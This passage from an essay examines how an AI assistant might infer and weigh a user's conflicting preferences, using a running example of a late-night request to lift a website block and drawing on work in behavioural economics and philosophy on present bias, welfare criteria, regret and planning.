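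Two further experiments tested how people explain Alice's and Beth's routes. One group of 120 had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café, and they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Ana's assistant may likewise interpret her request at 23:00 as temptation if it knows her history, but as a simple preference if it doesn't.

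None of this shows that the model recovers anyone's real preferences, since Alice and Beth are invented and the model's inferences are compared with what other people think of them. If people are too quick to explain behaviour by temptation, a model that matches their judgements will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

### Kale tomorrow, a donut today

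Preferences can also reverse without hyperbolic discounting. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) models a choice as the result of a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. The fast system proposes an action, and the deliberate system can override it with effort. Both discount the future exponentially, the fast system more steeply.

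A person on a diet is choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie, which have these rewards:

| | Fast system | Deliberate system |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1 | −1 |
| Kale | 0 | 1 |

Overriding the fast system costs ψ (psi) times the reward that system gives up. The person chooses the option with the higher deliberate reward minus this cost. For a snack now, the donut is worth −1 and the kale is worth 1 − ψ, so she eats the kale only if ψ is at most 2.

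Now suppose she chooses today what she will eat tomorrow. The deliberate system multiplies tomorrow's rewards by γ₂ and the fast system multiplies them by γ₁. The donut is then worth −γ₂ and the kale γ₂ − ψγ₁, so she chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. With γ₂ = 0.99 and γ₁ = 0.6, this limit is 3.3.

Someone whose ψ is 3 therefore eats a donut today, because the kale is worth −2 and the donut −1. She also orders kale for tomorrow, because a day ahead the kale is worth −0.81 and the donut −0.99. Self-control takes less effort in advance because the fast system gives little weight to tomorrow's donut.

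Peysakhovich also simulated people walking around a grid that contained a donut and a kale smoothie. He set ψ to 5, which is above both limits, so they would choose a donut even for tomorrow. However, the same calculation for a snack t steps away gives a limit of 2(γ₂/γ₁)^t, which reaches 5.4 at two steps. This roughly explains why people who started close to the donut ate it, while those who started far enough away walked around it to reach the kale.

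Standard inverse planning misread this behaviour even with the true discount rates and a large set of walks that had little randomness and started from all over the grid. It inferred that these people liked donuts, because some of them ate donuts and a consistent person would do so only if she liked them. An assistant that relied on this inference would offer one of them a donut rather than nothing. That would make the person worse off by the deliberate system's standard, although treating this standard as the person's own is a moral assumption as well as a psychological one.

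Inference with the correct two-system model found that only the fast system liked donuts. Inference was less reliable when the model was slightly wrong. The simulation included two versions of the fast system: a naive one that expects to get its way in future and a sophisticated one that doesn't. When Peysakhovich applied the naive model to simulated people with the sophisticated version, it made the same kind of mistake as the standard method. When he applied the sophisticated model to those with the naive version, it still put the preferences in the right order. He leaves open which version describes real people better. He also built the two systems into his simulated people, so the results show what would go wrong if real people worked this way but are not evidence that they do.

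### What behaviour can't reveal

These repairs work only if somebody knows which bias to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a person's behaviour alone, however much of it is observed, determines neither her biases nor her goals. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and for any reward function, some planner would produce that same behaviour.

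Suppose that the assistant knew exactly what Ana would do in every possible situation. All of these explanations would fit perfectly:

- She cares about nothing, and this is simply how she behaves.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and gets every choice wrong.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data, doesn't help here, because all three explanations are hardly longer than a bare description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation is more complicated, since it has to describe her career, her family and her weakness for late-night video separately. Reversing both the goals and the planner in that explanation also gives another of about the same length. This argument is only partly formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming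 language, and someone could design a strange language in which the sensible explanation is shortest.

More observation wouldn't help either, because the argument holds even if the observer knows everything she would do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or biases that can't come from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people are more likely to be mistaken in choices they regret the next morning. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

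Asking Ana doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because her answer is also behaviour. The assistant has to assume that she usually knows what she wants and says so. That is a reasonable assumption, but the people who build the assistant chose it rather than inferring it from the data.

Skalse and Abate show that a person's choices can leave their goals ambiguous even when the observer makes the right assumptions about bias. Suppose the assistant knows exactly how Ana discounts and has unlimited data. With β = 0.5, the earlier task, which costs 6 and brings a benefit of 8, is worth −2 on the day. So is a task that costs 3 and brings a benefit of 2, since −3 + 0.5 × 2 = −2. Without present bias, the tasks are worth +2 and −1, so only the first is worth doing.

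An observer cannot always tell the two tasks apart from a person's plans. The day before, only the first task looks worthwhile, but a naive person facing the second will make the same plan, and abandon it in the same way, if she gets a satisfaction worth 1 from making the plan itself. Someone who watched her for years could not tell whether she keeps failing to do something worthwhile or just enjoys making resolutions.

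Their theorem extends well beyond this example, to nearly every setting that ends after a limited number of steps, including any in which the person can affect which situation she reaches next. Whatever her true reward function is, another one produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best course of action for somebody who discounts steadily. The only exception is when she discounts the next step by the same amount as the steady discounter. So an assistant could predict Ana's behaviour perfectly without knowing what she would do without present bias, which is more useful to know.

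The theorem holds even if the alternative reward function is implausible. If an assistant can rule out that the person takes great pleasure in making plans, it eliminates one alternative, and ordinary knowledge about people rules out many more. But this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the person's choices.

### Reversals without present bias

So far, we have treated a reversal as a sign that something is wrong with the person's choices. It has at least two other possible explanations, in which she is neither biased towards the present nor inconsistent in what she wants.

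#### She learned something

Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose a snack a week in advance, and about half chose a healthy one. When the time came, the researchers unexpectedly let them change their choice, and only about 20% chose a healthy snack. Many researchers treat this as a classic case of time inconsistency.

Strack and Taubinsky show that consistent people could produce the same figures. Suppose that at snack time each person has a 20% chance of feeling overfull, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1 unit. Someone who doesn't know in advance how she will feel should order the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know in advance and the rest do, about 50% order the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. Everyone who switches goes from healthy to unhealthy.

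They prove a general version for choices along a single scale, such as how much of a job to do today, where a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Any pattern of revisions could come from a consistent person learning new information, unless she ranks one option above another beforehand and reverses that ranking *every time* she comes to choose. They know of no study of revised choices in which this happened.

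This standard is very demanding in Ana's case. Even if she asked to lift the block on 19 Wednesdays out of 20, she might be consistent. The video could be better than sleep by 1 on each of those 19 nights, and sleep better than the video by 20 on the other. On Sunday she doesn't know which kind of night Wednesday will be, so she sensibly sets the block.

That is possible but rather contrived. Strack and Taubinsky think it is probably no coincidence that revisions in most studies lean towards immediate gratification, and they don't claim that present bias is a myth. Their main concern is measuring it. In one of their examples, a person plans to split a job evenly between two days but on average does only 45% of it on the first day. The same data are consistent with a β anywhere from 0.15 (extreme present bias) to 8.17 (far more weight on the future than on the present), depending on what she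 learns about the difficulty of each day, when she learns it and how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant.

They also cite a food experiment that twice measured people's tendency to switch towards unhealthier options. The correlation between the two measurements was between 0.2 and 0.33, so stable differences between people explained only about 4% to 11% of the variation. If Ana's case is similar, the fact that she gave in to temptation last week is weak evidence of why she wants the block lifted tonight.

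#### She couldn't see far enough ahead

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a perfectly patient person who is bad at imagining the future. Her impression of a future event is its true value plus some random error. She knows that her impressions are unreliable, so she moves each one towards the average for events of that kind. Her estimate is:

average + D(t) × (impression − average)

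D(t) is the weight she gives to her impression of an event t days away. If the variance of her errors grows in proportion to t, then D(t) = 1/(1 + αt). Here α is the variance of the error at one day divided by the variance of the true values. This is the hyperbolic formula again, with α in place of k. When the average is zero, she behaves as if she were discounting the future, although she cares about it just as much as the present. A researcher who fitted a discount function to her choices would get D(t) and mistake it for impatience.

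They compare her to a driver who sees a pothole from a distance. Hitting a typical pothole would lower her utility by 1, hitting this one would lower it by 4, and steering around it would lower it by 2. At this distance, the variance of her error is nine times the variance in loss between potholes, so she gives her impression a weight of 1/10. On average she estimates the loss from hitting this one at 1 + 3/10 = 1.3, which is less than 2, so she drives on and hits it. She would have steered around it if she had seen it clearly.

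The same thing could happen to Ana at 23:00. She knows exactly what she would gain from watching the video but has only a vague idea of how she will feel when she tries to write in the morning. If most late nights do her little harm, she will underestimate the harm from one that does a lot.

Some evidence supports this account. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people divided work between the present and a later date, and those who had an extra hour to think chose more patiently. They also cite research on monkeys that discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task but very little in a similar task based on foraging. This difference is easier to explain if patience depends on understanding the situation. Gabaix and Laibson don't claim that poor foresight explains everything, and accept that it exists alongside present bias.

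The two explanations differ on how good Ana's judgement is on Wednesday. If she has present bias, she gives the next day less weight on Wednesday than she thought right on Sunday. If her problem is poor foresight, she still knows more about Thursday morning on Wednesday night than she did on Sunday. Her Wednesday choice may be wrong, but going back to her Sunday choice would mean relying on an even vaguer forecast.

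### Telling the explanations apart for Ana

One request to lift the block fits all of these explanations, but they make different predictions about what else the assistant would see.

| Evidence | Present bias | New information or circumstances | Poor foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks in advance for a block that she can't undo | Likely, if she foresees the problem | Unlikely, because she may need to react | Unlikely, because she sees no need to restrict herself |
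| Her requests follow particular events, such as a call from her brother | No special reason to expect this | Likely | No special reason to expect this |
| The assistant shows her how previous late nights affected her writing | Little effect | Little effect | She is more likely to drop the request |
| Her view the next morning | She regrets it, though she knew how she would feel | She usually still thinks it was reasonable | She is surprised by how tired she is |
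| Many similar nights | The requests continue | The requests depend on events | The requests become rarer as she learns |

Ana's decision to set up the website block suggests that she expected to be tempted. Gabaix and Laibson predict that people who merely forecast badly won't limit their own options unless somebody pays them, and they mention website blockers as one of the few exceptions in real markets. But the block took her only ten seconds to set up, and she may have assumed that she could reverse it, in which case it was closer to a reminder than a restriction. A wish for commitment is an imperfect test in any case. Strack and Taubinsky point out that people with present bias may refuse a commitment to stay flexible, and that others may accept one by mistake.

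The assistant could ask Ana whether she wants the block lifted only tonight or permanently. If she says permanently, she may have changed her goals or decided that the block was a bad idea. If she says only tonight, all three explanations in the table remain possible. Someone with present bias or unusual plans this evening would still want the block next Wednesday. Someone with poor foresight might too, because the video and the next morning are both hard to imagine a week ahead.

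If she loses interest in the video after being made to wait half an hour, the reason is unclear. The extra time may have helped her imagine the morning, or the video may have become less tempting because she couldn't watch it immediately. To distinguish these explanations, the assistant could show her what happened after previous late nights while leaving the video one click away. If she then changed her mind, that would suggest her original choice came from poor foresight.

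The most rigorous test uses prices. In a version of the snack experiment that Strack and Taubinsky propose, people state how much money, payable later, they would give up to get the snack they prefer. Suppose that a week in advance, someone values the healthy snack at $1 more than the unhealthy one. At snack time, she values it at $5 more on 20% of occasions and $1 less on the other 80%, an average of only $0.20 more. If she were consistent, her average valuation at snack time would match her advance valuation, however much her hunger varied, provided that hunger doesn't change what the later money is worth to her.

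Ana's assistant could in principle ask her on Sunday what she would give up to keep Wednesday's block, and ask again on a series of Wednesday nights. It has to be something she values equally on both days, such as money or an hour of her free time next month. If she would give up much more on Sundays than on the average Wednesday, that is evidence of time inconsistency. Collecting this evidence would take many weeks, and most people would find the questions very irritating.

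At 23:00 the assistant can only ask whether anything has changed since Sunday. Suppose it starts 50% confident in present bias, 30% in changed circumstances and 20% in poor foresight. Ana replies that a conference has just posted a talk she needs for tomorrow's section. If she would give such an answer 60% of the time when her circumstances had changed and 5% of the time when they hadn't, the probability of changed circumstances rises from 30% to 84%.

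The main concern is the 5%, because it could rise. If Ana learns that mentioning her chapter always gets the block lifted, she might give that kind of answer 30% of the time when nothing has changed, and the same reply would then raise the probability to only 46%. In this example the assistant could check when the conference posted the recording, but checking whether her brother had really called would be harder.

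## Deciding which goal should prevail

Suppose Ana is tired and wants to watch an episode of a series, though on Sunday she had hoped to prevent this. Her assistant has ruled out the unusual explanations, since no conference has posted a talk, her brother hasn't rung, and she still wants a career in research. Even if the assistant knew exactly why her choices conflict, it wouldn't know which of them is better for her. For that it would also need a welfare criterion, a rule for judging which of two outcomes is better for a person whose choices conflict.

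### Wednesday's choice or Sunday's plan

The two obvious criteria are what Ana wants now and what she planned earlier. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) sets out an argument for each.

One argument for following the current choice is that people may only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. Ana wasn't tired on Sunday, so she may have underrated an evening's rest, and on this view the assistant should lift the block. But this criterion makes her latest wish right by definition. If she asked for the block back ten minutes later, that would be right too, so acting on an urge could never be a mistake.

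One reason to favour the earlier plan is that a person who decides in advance is not yet facing the temptation. On that basis, the assistant should keep the block. But people's plans also depend on how they feel when they make them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point to another result from the experiment in which workers chose snacks a week ahead. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to order something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Ana's block may likewise reflect how she felt on a bad Sunday more than a considered view about Wednesdays.

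### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion for comparing options without deciding which of a person's goals should prevail. The first option is better than the second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available.

In their formal version, a choice situation has two parts: the set X of available options, and the conditions d in which the person chooses, such as the time or the way somebody presents the options. C(X, d) is the set of options she would be willing to choose in that situation, and G is the collection of choice situations that count. Option x is better than option y, written x P* y, if:

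for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

Suppose Ana has three options for Wednesday night, and that she would choose as follows:

| Available options | Choosing on Sunday | Choosing on Wednesday at 23:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep, or one episode | Sleep | One episode |
| Sleep, or watching until 2:00 | Sleep | Sleep |
| One episode, or watching until 2:00 | One episode | One episode |
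| All three | Sleep | One episode |

She never chooses to watch until 2:00 when she could do something else, so the rule ranks both sleep and a single episode above that. This gives the assistant a reason to turn off autoplay, whatever it does about the block. The rule doesn't rank sleep against one episode, because she chooses each at some point. It is also fragile. If she chose to watch until 2:00 on just one Wednesday when all three options were open, the rule could no longer rank that below anything.

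The conflict would disappear if "an episode chosen on Sunday" and "an episode chosen on Wednesday" counted as different options. Bernheim and Rangel reject this approach because nobody else could then use the choices as guidance. An assistant deciding for Ana would be considering "an episode chosen by the assistant", an option she has never accepted or refused.

The rule never ranks options in a circle. If it ranked sleep above an episode, an episode above a film, and a film above sleep, Ana could choose none of them when all three were available, but she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion ranks more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice that counts. To reach an answer about the episode, an assistant therefore has to overrule one of Ana's choices or find a reason not to count it.

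The gaps grow over longer periods. Bernheim and Rangel work out what their rule implies for someone with quasi-hyperbolic discounting if every way of arranging a decision counts, whether she makes it all at once or in stages. Suppose Ana has a mild present bias (β = 0.95, with periods of one day) and no ordinary discounting. If she made a single decision today, she would give up a pleasure tonight for a benefit in six weeks that was just over 1.05 times as large. But the rule ranks the later benefit higher only if it is at least about 8.6 times as large (1/0.95⁴²), because someone could split the decision into daily steps and her bias would apply afresh at each one. Bernheim and Rangel accept that in such cases the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with something like saving for retirement.

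### Leaving some choices out

If we exclude Wednesday's choices from G, the rule ranks sleep above the episode, and if we exclude Sunday's, it ranks the episode above sleep. The dispute is then about which choices to exclude, and Bernheim and Rangel consider several grounds for doing so.

They argue most firmly for doubting a choice when the person misunderstood her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be run over. Similarly, if Ana has forgotten her 8:00 meeting, her choice on Wednesday may not show what she wants.

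Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a misunderstanding of one's options, so impatience alone doesn't count as one. If Ana knows exactly how she will feel in the morning and still wants to watch the episode, they would need another reason to exclude her choice. Poor foresight is a better reason, but it may count against what she wanted on Sunday more than what she wanted on Wednesday, because her forecast on Sunday was vaguer.

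An assistant could instead follow the choice that Ana makes most often, though which choice that is depends on what one counts. On six days of the week she would probably say that she wants to sleep on Wednesday night, but on most Wednesday nights she might choose the episode. A rare situation can also be the best one for making a decision, for instance if only then has somebody explained the options clearly.

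Another possibility is to count only decisions that a person makes all at once, because these reflect a single point of view. Bernheim and Rangel show that in a standard problem of spreading consumption over time, the best plan is then the one she prefers at the start. This seems to favor Ana's view on Sunday, but partly because evidence about her later view is missing. On Wednesday she can't choose what happened on Monday, so none of her choices can reveal how she would now trade Monday's pleasures against tonight's. Without that information, nobody can establish that she objects to the plan as a whole. Once Wednesday arrives, the original plan is still one of the best that remain, but no longer the only one.

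### What Ana wants to want

Ana might be able to settle the matter herself. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug but also want not to act on the craving. If he then takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, but his idea also suggests a welfare criterion, which is that people are best off acting on the desires they want to act on.

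This criterion is attractive because it explains how an urge can be less than fully a person's own without relying on anyone else's opinion of it. It also lets the answer vary from night to night. The assistant should keep the block if Ana wants to watch the episode at 23:00 but wishes she didn't want to, and lift it if she is happy to be someone who takes Wednesday evening off.

The main objection is that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and it is unclear why it should have more authority than the desire it is about. Ana's wish that she didn't want to watch television may come from hearing her supervisor boast about never watching any. If her higher-order desires also need checking, she will need a third level of desires to check the second, and so on.

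Bernheim and Rangel find a similar regress in choices about choices. Ana could decide on Tuesday whether Sunday's choice or Wednesday's should count. But on Tuesday the episode is still a day away, so she would be judging from a distance, as she was on Sunday. Another decision about whether to trust Tuesday's would have the same problem.

### What a better-informed Ana would choose

The assistant could try to correct the errors behind Ana's actual choices instead of picking one of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" (small changes in how somebody presents options, meant to improve people's decisions), want to make people better off by their own judgment. They describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

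This approach is appealing because it respects a person's own judgement while removing her mistakes, and sometimes it works well. Infante and colleagues give the example of households that buy energy from a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing. The energy is identical, so we can safely assume that they would rather pay less. Similarly, if Ana wrongly believes that her supervisor has extended her deadline, the assistant can reasonably ask what she would do if she knew the truth.

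Which goal should prevail on an ordinary Wednesday depends on what the correction includes. If Ana could imagine Thursday morning vividly and accurately, she might keep the block, or she might still want the episode. If she also had complete self-control, she would probably choose sleep, but only because that correction already assumes that Wednesday's urge is the error.

#### The missing inner chooser

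Infante and colleagues raise a deeper objection to this approach, which they call preference purification. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, removing the faults should reveal the agent's consistent preferences. They see no good reason to believe that such an agent exists.

In one experiment, students who received a coffee mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

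Their main argument is a thought experiment about a man called Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. They imagine someone exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, and a memory containing every published fact. He knows precisely how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. None of this has to determine how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If it doesn't, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does, and Joe has no hidden preference for anyone to discover.

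The same could be true of Ana. With all the facts, she might conclude that neither an evening's rest nor a better morning of writing is worth more than the other, and then lean towards whichever is closer in time. Her choices on Sunday and Wednesday would both be reasonable, and there would be no point in looking for the one she "really" prefers.

Infante and colleagues think that Bernheim and Rangel's approach has a similar weakness. It is unhelpful unless some choices are excluded, and excluding the suspect ones is a way of purifying the data. Even then, it ranks options only where the remaining choices agree.

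#### Replies to the objection

One reply is that psychology does provide an inner chooser, the deliberate system in two-system models of the mind. Peysakhovich sees an advantage in these models because they give a consistent welfare criterion if the deliberate system's rewards are the person's true ones, whereas hyperbolic discounting leaves open which period's self matters. Infante and colleagues object that deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking, may exist largely to support it, and may be unable to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

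The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended a version of purification. As Infante and colleagues describe his view, a preference is a judgement about which option is better all things considered, so it can be mistaken like any other judgement. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions three claims he finds in their critique: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier for people rather than satisfy these preferences. Replying in *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

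The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Hausman doesn't claim that sound reasoning can rank every pair of options, and Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Their argument is strong when two options are good in different ways but weak when someone has got a fact wrong, and a late-night episode can involve both.

Infante and colleagues also allow a more modest use of consistent preferences. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. She has to decide somehow, so she can build a consistent model from those answers without claiming to have found what the patient wanted all along. An assistant could do the same with Ana's goals, but it would then have no grounds for telling her that, deep down, she wants to go to bed.

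### What is good for her

Perhaps the assistant should ask what would make Ana's life go better, rather than which of her preferences is the right one. The best argument for using objective wellbeing as the standard is that a person can be informed and consistent and still be wrong about what is good for her. Infante and colleagues report Hausman's view that satisfying even informed and rational preferences doesn't constitute wellbeing. Preferences are useful mainly as evidence of what is good for people, because people usually want what they reasonably believe will benefit them.

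The goods that Gabriel lists would probably favor sleep on Wednesday, since it helps both Ana's health and her work. But the list also includes autonomy, which an assistant reduces by refusing to unblock an adult's computer. There is no agreed way to weigh an hour of sleep against a small loss of autonomy. The list is more useful in extreme cases. If Ana hadn't slept for two nights, almost any reasonable weighting would favor sleep.

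Measuring Ana's happiness wouldn't avoid the problem. Infante and colleagues cite evidence that when people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, the weight they give each part depends on what they are thinking about. Ana might rate her life differently after a question about her chapter than after one about her friends. Bernheim argues that measuring wellbeing directly raises serious conceptual difficulties, as does inferring it from choices.

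The main objection, though, is that someone other than Ana has to choose the list and the weights. For an AI assistant, that would probably be the company that makes it.

### How she will judge it later

The best argument for relying on Ana's later judgement is that she will know how Wednesday turned out. If she is exhausted on Thursday morning, she will probably wish that the assistant had kept the block. But research on regret suggests that her view of Wednesday may be different again at other times in her life.

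Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, argue that people increasingly regret having chosen virtue over pleasure, because guilt about indulging fades while the feeling of having missed out grows. They use "hyperopia", or long-sightedness, to mean an excessive concern with the future. In one of their studies, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009), college students thought they had relaxed too much during a recent winter break, but had studied and worked too much during the previous year's. The same pattern appeared when alumni looked back on winter breaks from 40 years earlier. Regret about not having indulged grew with time, and regret about not having worked, studied or saved declined.

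Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *Remedying Hyperopia*, then tested whether thinking about distant regret changes what people choose. They asked 91 travellers at a train station to take part, and some of them read about two people who had faced the same decision. One had gone on holiday and the other had worked for extra money. When the decision had been made a day earlier, 43% thought the person who had worked would feel more regret, compared with 72% when it had been made 20 years earlier.

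The travellers then made the same choice for themselves, as a hypothetical. Of those who had read about the decision made 20 years ago, 63% chose the holiday, compared with 40% of those who had read about yesterday's decision and 38% of a group that had read about neither. Each group had only about 30 people, and the difference between 63% and 40% would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test.

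In a second experiment, 122 students chose between two real lottery prizes: a $30 voucher for a drugstore chain and a year's subscription to a nightlife and entertainment guide. Before choosing, one group predicted which choice they would regret more in ten years, a second predicted this for the next day, a third for an unspecified time, and a fourth made no prediction. Of those who thought ten years ahead, 68% chose the guide, compared with 34% to 40% in the other groups.

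These experiments show that a distant viewpoint makes pleasure look better, but not that the distant viewpoint is right. Predicting what one will regret in ten years is different from regretting it. The winter-break study asked about real regrets, but alumni are mostly people whose studying worked out, so the sample would leave out students who enjoyed the holiday and then failed their exams. People also find it easier to wish they had worked less once the work is finished and they have its benefits.

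The findings don't apply to every indulgence either. In an earlier draft of their 2006 paper, Keinan and Kivetz accept that long-term smokers who become seriously ill and compulsive buyers who fall deeply into debt are likely to regret what they did. In Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake*, Kivetz says the results apply to everyday dilemmas where the right answer isn't always clear.

Among the travellers who judged the 20-year-old decision, 53% used words such as "life", "fun", "memory" or "special" in their explanations, compared with 10% of those who judged yesterday's. The regret people expect also seems limited to missing memorable experiences. At 50, Ana might well regret having turned down a film with her brother because of a chapter, but she is unlikely to remember missing one episode on an ordinary Wednesday, let alone regret it.

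Her later judgement also depends partly on what she does now. If she finishes the chapter and becomes a researcher, she will look back with a researcher's values and probably approve of the sacrifice. If she leaves and becomes a teacher, she may think she wasted her evenings. The assistant therefore can't simply defer to her later judgement, because its help now affects what that judgement will be.

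### Is the long-term goal the real one?

When goals conflict, many people assume that the longer-term one is what the person really wants, and there are good reasons to give it some extra weight. Ana has wanted a research career on thousands of days and in many moods, while her wish to watch the episode may not last until midnight. The career also supports other things she cares about, and a missed deadline can be harder to put right than a missed episode.

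These reasons concern how stable, connected and reversible a goal is. Long-term goals often do better on all three, but they shouldn't prevail just because they are long-term, and they can have their own problems.

Long-term goals can be mistaken because people know least about the distant future. Ana, for example, may be picturing a career of reading and writing when most of it would be grant applications. People find out within hours whether a short-term wish was mistaken, but they can hold a mistaken long-term goal for years because nothing has tested it yet.

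People can take their long-term goals from others. Suppose Ana says she wants to be an academic but is reluctant to work in the evenings. Her parents may have wanted an academic in the family, or she may have spent so long among doctoral students that no other job seems respectable. If so, the goal's stability shows only that the pressure has been constant, and her reluctance could be better evidence of what she wants than her stated ambition.

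They can also be excessive, as the regret studies suggest. A person can sincerely want a career and still give it more of her life than it is worth to her.

Even a genuine and sensible long-term goal doesn't have to take priority every evening. How much Ana's career matters to her is a separate question from how much tonight affects it. The six weeks before her deadline contain about 30 weeknights, and losing one will hardly affect whether she becomes a researcher. She could reason this way every night until she had lost all 30, but Keinan and Kivetz point out that restraint carries the same risk. Cancelling one holiday does no harm because there will be another next year, and someone who reasons like this each year may never go.

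So an assistant should consider Ana's recent evenings as well as the current one. If she has worked late on 12 of the last 14 nights, her long-term interests may favour the episode. If she has watched until midnight on 12 of them, her long-term interests probably favour the block. An assistant that always favoured the chapter would give the same answer in both cases.

### Answering to a role

All of these criteria are meant to establish what is best for Ana. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) instead proposes that an AI system serving someone in a particular role should follow the norms of that role. On this view, a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and not simply follow one individual's preferences or the whole of human morality.

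The paper argues that existing training methods already do something like this, although researchers describe them as aligning AI with human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. Those people are usually applying standards such as harmlessness, not reporting what they would want as users, and the model learns an approximation of those standards from their judgements.

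An advantage of this for Ana's assistant is that it can handle most requests without a complete ranking of her goals. A good human assistant can carry out instructions, point out a clash in the diary and keep confidences without deciding whether her employer's career is worth the evenings he gives up for it. Most requests to an AI assistant are similar, and a theory of welfare wouldn't help with them.

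The request at 23:00 is harder because following instructions is one of the norms, and Ana has given two that conflict. Roles also differ in their norms for this situation. If a hotel guest books a wake-up call and then asks the receptionist to let him sleep, she will let him sleep. A personal trainer whose client asks to skip the last set will probably argue. The receptionist treats the current choice as decisive, while the trainer gives some weight to the earlier plan. Each role's norms partly settle which goal should prevail, but somebody still has to decide which role an AI assistant should resemble. Human roles have had a long time to develop their norms, but the AI assistant's role is new, and the companies defining it may profit when people use their products more.

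Appealing to roles therefore changes who makes the choice and when, but someone still has to make it. The assistant would follow a general policy that Ana could read, compare with others and reject beforehand, instead of judging her welfare afresh at 23:00. She could also choose the role, by asking on Sunday for a trainer instead of a receptionist. If she tried to cancel that role on Wednesday, the assistant would have to decide whether she still could.

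## Handling plans, commitments and changes of mind

If the block Ana arranged on Sunday only reflected how she felt that day, she should be able to cancel it on Wednesday if she feels differently. If it was part of a plan, it should outlast some changes of feeling, but not all.

### What a plan does

Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why people plan ahead instead of deciding everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time, which is often short when they have to act. People also need to coordinate their activities with one another and with what they themselves will do later.

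Plans help by settling questions in advance. The philosopher Bratman gives the example of his intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He then has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, so he compares only a taxi and a bus. Unless something relevant changes, he doesn't reconsider whether to fly on Sunday. A plan therefore raises further questions, rules out answers incompatible with it, and is not readily reconsidered.

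Ana's plan to finish her chapter works the same way. It required her to decide when to write, and if she chose weekday mornings, that rules out most late nights. When she reconsiders the block, she is also partly reconsidering these earlier decisions.

### When to reopen a plan

A person has to reconsider a plan when she learns that she can't carry it out, but has no reason to when she learns of a further advantage of it. Bratman is most interested in the cases in between. For example, someone arrives at a theatre to see a play and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, or that he could hear a string quartet instead. He might choose differently if he stopped to think, but it can still be reasonable for him to see the play. Reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans he has built around this one, so it is worthwhile only if the benefit of switching would outweigh the lost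 time and disruption.

People rarely do this calculation and mostly rely on habit. Bratman judges such habits by how well they serve a person's desires in the long run. But a habit that is good by this standard may sometimes lead someone to keep to a plan when she can see that dropping it would be better, even allowing for the time and effort of rethinking. Following the habit would then be a kind of superstition. Bratman answers that she must reconsider when the case is obvious, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement.

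Ana may have such a reason, since she probably set up the block expecting to be tempted later. If it seems obvious to her at 23:00 that one episode will do no harm, that is weaker evidence than if it seemed obvious at noon.

The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks that people should sometimes keep to a plan even when dropping it is obviously better. In one example, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she really intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill but not kill her. He pays in the morning, so by the afternoon she has nothing to gain from drinking. If she knows at midnight that she will then decide not to drink, she can't intend to drink and doesn't get the money. McClennen recommends being a "resolute" chooser who drinks anyway, because only someone like that gets paid. Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon drinking is plainly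 pointless.

Whether to keep Ana's block doesn't depend on which of them is right, because when she asks to lift it at 23:00, keeping it can still give her a night's sleep. Her case would be closer to the toxin puzzle if she asked at 4:00, when it would be too late for that.
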